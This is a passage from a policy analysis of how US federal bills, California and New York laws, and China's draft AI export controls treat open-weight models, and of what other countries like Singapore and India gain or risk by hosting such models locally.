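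Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If publishing weights counts as release, open-weight models would be checked before publication, the only point at which a check on them can fully work. A wrong refusal would also harm open-weight developers more than closed ones, because offering a restricted version through a hosted service instead would mean giving up publication.

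Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Congress would have to decide whether developers of open-weight models are liable for the actions of copies that someone else has altered.

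Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. Moonshot would publish about three major models in those 18 months at its usual pace. It would also be hard to place American evaluators inside a company in Beijing, so the strictest of the bills would probably bind American developers far more than Chinese ones.

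### California and New York

SB 1047 would have forbidden developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, including through a version that someone else had altered, so open-weight developers would have had to consider what others might do with their models. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not other copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

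A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as a transparency-first approach that gathers evidence for future rules. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report before deployment, and deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The largest developers must also explain how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft. Developers may therefore publish weights under the law, but they must explain the risks first.

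New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. In both states, revenue determines only whether a developer owes the extra duties for large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The House draft of June 2026 would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. A well-funded lab could therefore have given away a frontier model without owing any duties, a gap that the July FRONTIER bill closed.

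That bill would also have stopped states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

### Energy and water

Energy and water play no visible part in these decisions about release. The Action Plan covers data centres and the power grid in a separate chapter, and President Trump signed an order to speed up data-centre permits on the day the plan came out. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths, injuries and property damage from weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control, and Trahan's summary lists no duty to report energy or water use. SB 53 comes closest, because it includes plans for a public computing cluster to support AI that is, among other things, "sustainable", but it does not make sustainability a condition for publishing a model.

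The November chip rule could still have local effects because it changes who may rent computing power in particular data centres. But The Business Times reports that data centre operators in Asia are approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. If they succeed, the chips will keep running and people living nearby will notice little difference, even though fewer of the chips will be used to train models whose weights anyone can download.

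## Why is China considering limits on its own models, and what would they mean for other countries?

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese limits on them would affect users in many other countries. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced AI, including the largest models. Companies could still publish weights, but they would need a licence for the most advanced technology. The government promises to grant these licences automatically.

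### Why China has supported open weights

One reason China is considering limits is a shortage of computing power. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate put China's total as high as $98 billion. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Luong is an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. Her paper treats China's policy as a challenge for the United States to meet.

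Publishing weights helps a company that is short of chips, because other companies can host its model and outside developers can improve it. Publishing them may also help Chinese chipmakers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Once a model's weights are public, any chipmaker can tune its products to run that model well. Otherwise, each chipmaker would have to negotiate a private agreement with the developer to do so.

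Luong describes two "loops". In the first, adoption abroad leads to more improvements, which attract more users. In the second, factories, warehouses and robots that use cheap models produce specialised data, which developers can use to improve the next models. Luong argues that American chip controls do little to stop this second loop. She expects the advantage to grow but does not measure it. The advantage depends more on cheap, capable models than on public weights, and a factory that runs its own copy does not automatically send data back to the developer.

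*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief, gives more weight to the companies' own choices. It covers the models and their developers in more detail than Beijing's strategy. It concludes that state support has played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but does not fully explain it, and that this support may not continue. Baidu, whose chief executive had long praised closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 after competitors had succeeded with open ones.

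Trust is another commercial reason for publishing weights. A director at Z.ai said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market, because people there would not accept its hosted service. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but held back Qwen 3 Max.

Beijing also has a security reason to want open weights. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off their access.

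### From a proposal for tiers to a draft list

Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, proposed three tiers of control at a May 2026 roundtable on open-source technology held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic, general-purpose technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology affecting national security would stay closed or be open only within a strictly controlled group.

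That was one scholar's proposal. The events that followed also differ in how much official weight they carry.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May | Chen proposes three tiers | Academic proposal |
| Early July | Commerce Ministry discusses limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai | Press report by Reuters |
| 17 July | President Xi Jinping calls for both open source and secure, controllable AI | Official speech |
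| Late July | Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, explains the tiered approach | State media |
| 16 October | Two ministries publish draft export controls and require registration | Official text: the list is a draft, but registration is binding |
| 22 October | Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered | State media |

The options Reuters reported went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, according to Cheung and Wang. But Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* noted that summer that nothing had been decided. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that any limits might appear in the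 next revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, and they appeared there in October.

*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), a notice from the commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. The public had until 15 November to comment, and a final version is to follow. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies.

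Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that China's proposed rules would ban exports of models trained on its "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that other exports, including models with more than 2 trillion parameters, would need a licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro is over that threshold, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is far below it despite scoring almost as well.

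The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users. The table follows the ministry spokesperson's answers in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How foreign users get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They already have published weights | Not controlled |
| The developer publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence required |
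| The developer runs it in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| They use an API, app or website | Not controlled |
| They run a lightweight version on their own device | Not controlled |

A Chinese company would therefore find it easier to release a restricted model to the whole world than to install it privately for one foreign bank. The American rule of January 2025 had a similar effect. The spokesperson presents the automatic licence as support for open-source development and says exporters could essentially proceed as soon as they report. But officials would learn of each release in advance, and they could later withdraw the automatic licence for the most capable models.

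How officials classify general-purpose models could matter more than the parameter limit. The draft prohibits exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restricts exports of AI technology that helps find software flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do both. If officials classified such a model as prohibited technology, it presumably could not get an automatic licence. If they applied the ban only to specialised hacking tools, most open-weight releases could continue.

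So far the releases have continued. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights within three weeks of the draft. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax as covering both open release and licensing for use overseas.

### Is China turning toward control?

Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American security think tank, Cheung and Wang argued in August that Beijing was "converging" on tiers. They cited the court roundtable, the work of several legal scholars, the state broadcaster's commentary and the reported ministry talks, but acknowledged that none of this had become law. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) likewise suggested that limits might now be necessary.

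In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who also co-wrote the Stanford brief, sees no settled policy. Webster notes that Xi called for openness in his speech but also demanded security, and that Chinese leaders have long insisted on both. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but did not, so Webster infers that officials considered the risks acceptable.

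The October draft partly supports each side. The spokesperson described it as reflecting "graded and classified" management, which is close to what Cheung and Wang predicted. But the draft offers automatic licences for publishing frontier technology, whereas Chen's scheme would require a security assessment. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports a calmer view from a consultant at Sinolytics, a Berlin firm, that an export control is usually not an export ban.

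Accounts of the motive also differ. The spokesperson said that the controls target no particular country and are meant to keep AI safe and under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes them as part of China's competition with Washington. The controls may serve both purposes, since the draft covers solar manufacturing and biotechnology as well as hacking tools.

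Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are more likely to change Beijing's mind than dissidents' use of open models. He doubts that officials fear the latter, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online in China without being traced. K3.1 Pro, released after he wrote, is much better at hacking than Kimi K3, so such attacks are more likely now than they were in August.

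A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that could threaten China. Z.ai benefits from open release, and the argument applies better to large-scale use than to single attacks, which can require little computing power.

### What other countries gain, and what they still lack

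Many governments already rely on open weights made elsewhere. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four used both approaches, so 23 of the 40 depended at least partly on existing open weights.

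A country with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the supplier withdraws. The American order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's hosted models made this protection more valuable, and China's draft limits would not remove it. By running its own copy, a ministry can also keep citizens' records inside the country.

A country that uses a Chinese open model cannot count on getting the next version. An old model may be good enough for translation or sorting records for years, but it could soon be too weak for cyber defence. The country can switch to another developer's open model, such as Mistral Large 4, or train its own if it has the chips, data and staff.

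If Beijing later stopped granting automatic licences but left APIs uncontrolled, foreigners could use the newest Chinese models only through a Chinese company's service. They would depend on a supplier that could cut them off, a risk many of them chose open weights to avoid.

Hosting a model locally does not remove censorship either because, as Webster notes, developers build some political discipline into the weights themselves. Further training can weaken it, as the American company Perplexity showed in 2025 with a modified version of DeepSeek R1. But someone first has to find the biased answers, including those in the languages of the country using the model. Closed-weight models can have such biases too.

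CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models would merely replace one dependency with another. The warning holds for future versions and for any services a country buys with the model, which Sharma expects to be the main source of dependence, but less so for a copy the country already has.

Access may also come to depend on diplomacy. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. The October announcement promises members easier exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Non-members can also use published weights, so this preference would matter most if China began to publish less. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt China's open models will also come to accept the accompanying technical standards and rules.

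### Singapore, India and the cost of local hosting

Singapore and India both use open weights to rely less on foreign services, but they treat the physical demands differently. Singapore's 2023 national AI strategy calls for more domestic computing power. The country's national AI programme builds models for Southeast Asian languages and based a recent one on Alibaba's Qwen. Using Qwen meant the programme didn't have to train a large model from scratch, but left it dependent on Alibaba for a better base model.

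India, a lower-middle-income country, puts more emphasis on hardware. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, offers start-ups and researchers subsidised time on tens of thousands of chips. It also supports Indian companies that train their own models. In January 2025 the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. The most powerful of these chips still come from abroad, so India has reduced its dependence on foreign AI services more than its dependence on foreign chipmakers.

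Local hosting also brings the demand for power and water into the country. If an eight-chip server able to run Kimi K3 drew 15 kilowatts all year, it would use about 131 megawatt-hours. Generating that electricity would take about 170 cubic metres of water, at the rate that applied to Olmo 3's electricity. One server is a small load for any country, but a thousand would draw 15 megawatts, not counting cooling.

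Singapore, which has little land and few energy sources of its own, rations power for data centres. It paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Its 2024 roadmap offered at least 300 megawatts of new capacity and asked operators to use energy and water more efficiently. The thousand servers in the example would take 5 percent of those 300 megawatts.

None of the IndiaAI Mission's seven parts covers power or water. Those questions fall largely to other ministries and to the states, several of which exempt data centres from electricity duty to attract them. The Chinese provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have gone further, offering to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, according to Luong. Such discounts make local AI cheaper for users but do not reduce its electricity use.
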